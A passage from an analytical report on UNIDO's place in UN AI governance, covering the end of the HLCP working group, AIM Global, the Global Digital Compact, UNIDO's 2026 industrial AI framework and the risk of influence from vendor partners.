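Whether UN agencies can coordinate as equals was still disputed when HLCP decided the working group's future. In October 2024, HLCP extended the group for 12 months and asked for a few practical outputs, according to UN CEB. It ended the group's mandate a year later. UNIDO has since relied mostly on channels that it runs or helps to run.

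### From working group to stand-alone mechanism

The main product of the extra year was the UN AI Resource Hub, a public catalogue of UN work on AI. The UN Development Programme (UNDP), ITU and UNESCO built it from ITU's existing annual survey. It held more than 700 initiatives when the group reported in October 2025 and over 800 projects by March 2026, according to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026).

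The Hub partly provides the combined toolbox that the working group proposed in the white paper. The toolbox was meant to hold instruments such as standards and guides, but the Hub mostly holds projects. It can help governments find UNIDO's work on small manufacturers, but it gives UNIDO no say over policy.

HLCP ended the group's mandate at its meeting in Vienna on 2 and 3 October 2025. The committee's chair had already announced, on guidance from the chair of CEB, that HLCP's subsidiary groups are temporary and serve coordination inside the UN system, so the decision does not seem to reflect unhappiness with the group. UNIDO sent two delegates, Cecilia Ugaz Estrada and Denis Ulin, but the UN Chief Executives Board's *Report of the High-level Committee on Programmes at its fiftieth session* (2025) attributes no statement on AI to either. Members gave examples of how AI was becoming relevant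 to their mandates, including climate data, intellectual property and space, but none of the recorded examples concerns industry.

Members strongly supported a proposal from ITU and UNESCO to continue the group as a stand-alone mechanism outside HLCP. The two agencies now co-chair it and act as its secretariat, according to ITU's *Collaboration with the United Nations System* (2026). They promised to consult members on new terms of reference, but none appear to be public, and ITU's description of the mechanism does not name its members. UNIDO is probably still a member, because it belonged to the old group and the new one covers over 60 UN entities.

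The terms of reference matter to any agency that wants to influence a joint text. It is unclear who would now approve a paper in HLCP's place, or whether CEB would have to endorse it.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments had meanwhile set up two AI processes. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly settled the terms of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss how to respond to them. The Assembly provided little money for either. It asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates", drawing on the working group among others, and encouraged voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The Assembly may decide in 2027 whether to continue the panel and the dialogue, according to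 CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, for three-year terms from 12 February 2026, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. They serve as individuals, so UNIDO has no seat. On 6 July the panel presented a preliminary report warning that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

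The Dialogue opened in Geneva the same day. More than 3,000 people took part over two days, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Gaps between countries in access to AI were a recurring theme, which fits UNIDO's focus on industrial development.

Whether UNIDO took part is uncertain. It is not part of the joint secretariat, which consists of ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), with support from the Secretary-General's office. UNIDO had a chance to contribute beforehand, when the organizers consulted UN bodies through the working group, but ITU does not record which agencies replied.

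### AIM Global

UNIDO has much more control over AIM Global, the alliance that the working group cited in the white paper as an example of cooperation with companies. UNIDO launched it on 6 July 2023 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

Accounts differ on whether Huawei helped launch the alliance. According to Asia Electronics Industry's *UNIDO Lead in Promoting AI for Industry, Manufacturing*, Huawei launched it with UNIDO and other partners. UNIDO (2023) names the Shanghai city government and its own Shanghai investment office among the founding partners, but mentions Huawei only as a panellist and as a company with which it had recently announced a strategic partnership. Huawei was close to the alliance from the start and may have been a founder, since UNIDO did not give a full list.

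UNIDO's digital division is the secretariat and manages the resources. A steering committee sets long-term goals and monitors performance, risk and compliance with ethical and legal standards, while working groups carry out projects for particular industries. UNIDO's *Alliance Structure* describes the committee as "advisory" but also as supervising the organization, so it is unclear whether the committee could stop a project or expel a member.

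Members sign *The AIM Global Pledge*, a two-page UNIDO document that commits them to transparency and accountability, inclusiveness, collaboration for innovation, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. The wording is broad. For example, signatories promise to obey the relevant laws and to use AI systems that reduce energy consumption and waste, but they do not promise to test a machine before workers use it or to report an accident. The pledge contains no inspections or penalties. If a member sold a factory an unsafe system, UNIDO could remind the member of the pledge, but any remedy would have to come from a contract or a court.

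The alliance also works through centres of excellence, which offer training and help transfer technology. UNIDO, the Shanghai government and China's industry ministry opened one in Shanghai in July 2024, according to eTrade for all's *UNIDO, Shanghai Municipality and MIIT launch AIM Global Centre of Excellence*. A year later, the centre hosted a forum on AI standards that drew more than 200 experts and other representatives, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China. Hosting such a forum brings UNIDO close to the people who write technical standards but does not let it set them.

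In 2025 UNIDO began a second phase of the alliance, which it intends to produce practical AI solutions through regional chapters and more centres. By 2026 the alliance had over 200 partners, according to an article UNIDO wrote for the OPEC Fund (2026), but there is much less evidence of results. UNIDO (2025) lists pilots that assess rice quality in Ghana, trace cocoa and coffee in Cameroon and monitor beehives in Egypt. It also credits projects in Namibia and Venezuela with better water management and higher crop yields, but does not state the size of the increase or the baseline. To show that AI raised yields, UNIDO would need data from similar farms that did not use it.

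Nearly all of these examples concern farm products, which makes sense for UNIDO because crop processing is a large part of industry in many poor countries. But examples such as a beehive monitor in Egypt are little help in judging whether a robot is safe to work beside.

### The Global Digital Compact and the World Summit

UNIDO has a more senior position in the work on the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in September 2024. The Compact has five objectives. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, it and UNIDO co-chair the UN working group on the second, an inclusive digital economy. AI governance comes under the fifth. According to ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2025), ITU, UNESCO and ODET lead the UN sub-group on AI, which now meets regularly with the former HLCP working group. UNIDO describes its role in the fifth objective more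 vaguely, saying in its slides that it is "substantially contributing".

The co-chairs have mainly looked for projects to support. In July 2025 they opened a worldwide call for digital solutions that could help underserved communities, and UNIDO and its partners announced the winners at an event in New York that September. UNIDO reported that more than 100 AI leaders attended and that companies made commitments there, but it gave no amounts.

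A co-chair can put small manufacturers on the agenda of a group that might otherwise talk mostly about online trade, but it cannot spend another agency's budget or force a government to act. Governments will review the Compact in 2027, which gives the co-chairs a deadline.

UNIDO's other standing role comes from the World Summit on the Information Society, held in two parts in 2003 and 2005. Governments agreed on "action lines" there, and UN agencies share the follow-up. UNIDO co-facilitates four, which cover the role of public authorities, access to information, capacity-building and the enabling environment, meaning the laws and policies that firms work under. Facilitators hold sessions at an annual forum and report on progress. In December 2025 the General Assembly called for road maps linking each action line to the Sustainable Development Goals and the Compact. UNIDO can use the drafting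 to bring in industrial policy, although ITU coordinates the process and the road maps will not oblige anyone to provide funding.

ScaleX, a programme that UNIDO reports under the summit, shows how UNIDO's priorities differ from the white paper's. The working group wanted sandboxes for testing ways of assessing AI risk. ScaleX also offers "policy sandboxes", but UNIDO describes them as a way for governments to adapt their policies so that new products reach the market more easily. A government could use one sandbox for both purposes, but it would have to decide in advance what happens when a product sells well and fails a safety test.

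UNIDO reports much of the same work through several channels. For example, it describes AIM Global in its summit report as a way of carrying out the Compact. Anyone adding up UNIDO's activities from these documents could mistakenly count the alliance three times.

### The 2026 framework for industrial AI

In July 2026, again at the Shanghai conference, UNIDO (2026) launched a white paper of its own, *AI for Industry: A Governance Framework*. UNIDO named three partners, the British Standards Institution (BSI), Tsinghua University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, and said there were others. The framework is non-binding guidance, but it is the clearest sign that UNIDO has moved from helping firms adopt AI, as in its 2021 guide, towards advising on how to govern it.

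The framework has six principles: safety, reliability, transparency, accountability, inclusiveness and sustainability. UNIDO named them in its announcement without defining them, so the following example is only an illustration. In a plant that uses AI to guide its welding robots and inspect the welds, safety would require a robot to stop when a worker steps into its path. Reliability would mean that the inspection system still finds cracks after the plant changes its steel supplier. Transparency would let an inspector see why the system rejected a part, and accountability would require someone to answer for a bad batch that it passed. Inclusiveness might mean that a workshop with 15 employees could afford the system and run it in the local language. Sustainability would cover the electricity the system uses and the scrap it creates or prevents.

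The principles can conflict, and the six headings do not settle which should take priority. A robot that stops at every uncertain movement is safer but produces less, and the most accurate inspection model may be one that its supplier won't let outsiders examine.

Unlike the AIM Global pledge, the new list has a separate heading for sustainability but none for privacy or collaboration. It also has no heading for human oversight, one of the ten UN principles of 2022. The framework may well cover privacy and oversight under accountability or safety. Both matter in a factory, where a camera that inspects welds can also record how fast each welder works.

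The framework's other main element is a way of "assessing and managing AI performance readiness levels". The phrase resembles technology readiness levels, NASA's nine-step scale for rating how close a technology is to practical use. If the two work alike, a plant would first try the weld inspector on stored images, then run it beside human inspectors, and let it reject parts by itself only after it had passed a test at each stage.

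Jason Slater, who heads UNIDO's division for digital transformation and AI, described a different kind of measure. APP's *New AI initiatives create ‘window of opportunity’ for developing countries* reports him as saying that the framework contains readiness indicators to help countries assess where they stand in adopting AI and find a way forward. The framework may include both kinds of measure, but a country's readiness doesn't show whether a particular system works. A country with reliable electricity, good data and trained engineers can still have a plant whose inspection system misses cracks. Neither UNIDO's announcement nor Slater's interview gives the number of levels or the test for moving up a level, and a plant manager would need to know both before using the scale to approve a machine.

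With IBM, UNIDO planned to introduce a second readiness tool, the AI & Digital for Industry Navigator (AIDIN), during the General Assembly's September 2026 session. AIDIN rates a country on infrastructure, data, innovation ecosystem, capital and governance, and suggests steps based on the ratings, according to UNGA Guide's *Scaling Industrial AI Responsibly*. It is unclear how AIDIN relates to the indicators in the Shanghai framework.

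UNESCO, UNDP and ITU also offer readiness assessments. UNIDO can fairly argue that a general assessment overlooks what factories need, but that argument does less to justify two UNIDO tools that appeared within about two months of each other. A small industry ministry may not have the staff to complete both.

### Working with firms that sell the technology

UNIDO says it offers "a neutral platform" to governments and companies, but several of its partners sell the technology it advises on. A vendor can influence guidance without saying anything false, for example by describing a factory's problem as one its product solves and leaving out a cheaper repair that would work as well. A readiness tool could have the same bias if it gave countries higher scores for buying cloud services. Ministries might notice only years later, when they tried to change suppliers and found that moving their data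 was expensive.

Members of AIM Global contribute to what UNIDO writes. Under the pledge, UNIDO and the members will work together on ethical guidelines and policy recommendations to governments, among other things. In a report on industrial policy, UNIDO thanked alliance members for "substantive contributions and feedback". Vendors therefore have an opportunity to slant UNIDO's advice, but this does not show that any did, because the alliance is also open to research bodies and civil society.

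UNIDO still has strong reasons to work with these firms. In 2024 it presented a tool that helps coffee farmers and traders keep their supply chains free of deforestation and comply with regulations. The tool runs on Google's AI, cloud and geospatial data, according to the United Nations' *Digital Future for All* (2024). UNIDO would struggle to build anything similar alone. IBM, the Japanese technology company NTT DATA and others have pledged expertise, mentorship and funding, according to the trade portal eTrade for all. Engineers who have installed inspection systems also know how those systems break down, and guidance written without their help would probably be vaguer than what UNIDO has now.

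Working with companies that compete with each other gives UNIDO some protection against bias toward one vendor, since Huawei, Google and IBM are unlikely to agree on whose cloud a factory should use. But they all gain if factories buy more AI, so their rivalry will not lead any of them to argue for buying less.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) based its conclusions on AI in manufacturing on discussions among experts from government ministries, employers and trade unions in 54 countries, according to eTrade for all. The unions had a reason to bring up the drawbacks of automation. By contrast, UNIDO named no union or association of small firms among the partners in its framework, though its unnamed partners may include some.

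Governments have interests here as well as companies. eTrade for all reported that China said in 2024 that it supported UNIDO's AI work with personnel and funding. UNIDO launched the alliance, the Shanghai centre and the framework at the same Chinese conference. UNIDO explains that it draws on China's extensive expertise, which is reasonable given how much manufacturing China does. The risk is that guidance for developing countries comes to favour Chinese suppliers or standards, though BSI's part in the framework and IBM's in AIDIN provide some balance.

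UNIDO has also been careful about the World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. APP reported that Slater, when asked whether UN bodies would work with it, said, "We will be partners", and then added, "We will observe, we will wait and see".

The white paper describes how the World Health Organization has experts filter companies' advice before governments decide. UNIDO could use the same model with partners that have something to sell. Its steering committee could do the filtering, but UNIDO does not state in its description how many seats companies hold. It could publish that number, and state in each guide who drafted it, who paid for it and which company comments UNIDO accepted. A ministry offered AIDIN can also ask whether a country could reach the top rating without buying anything IBM sells.
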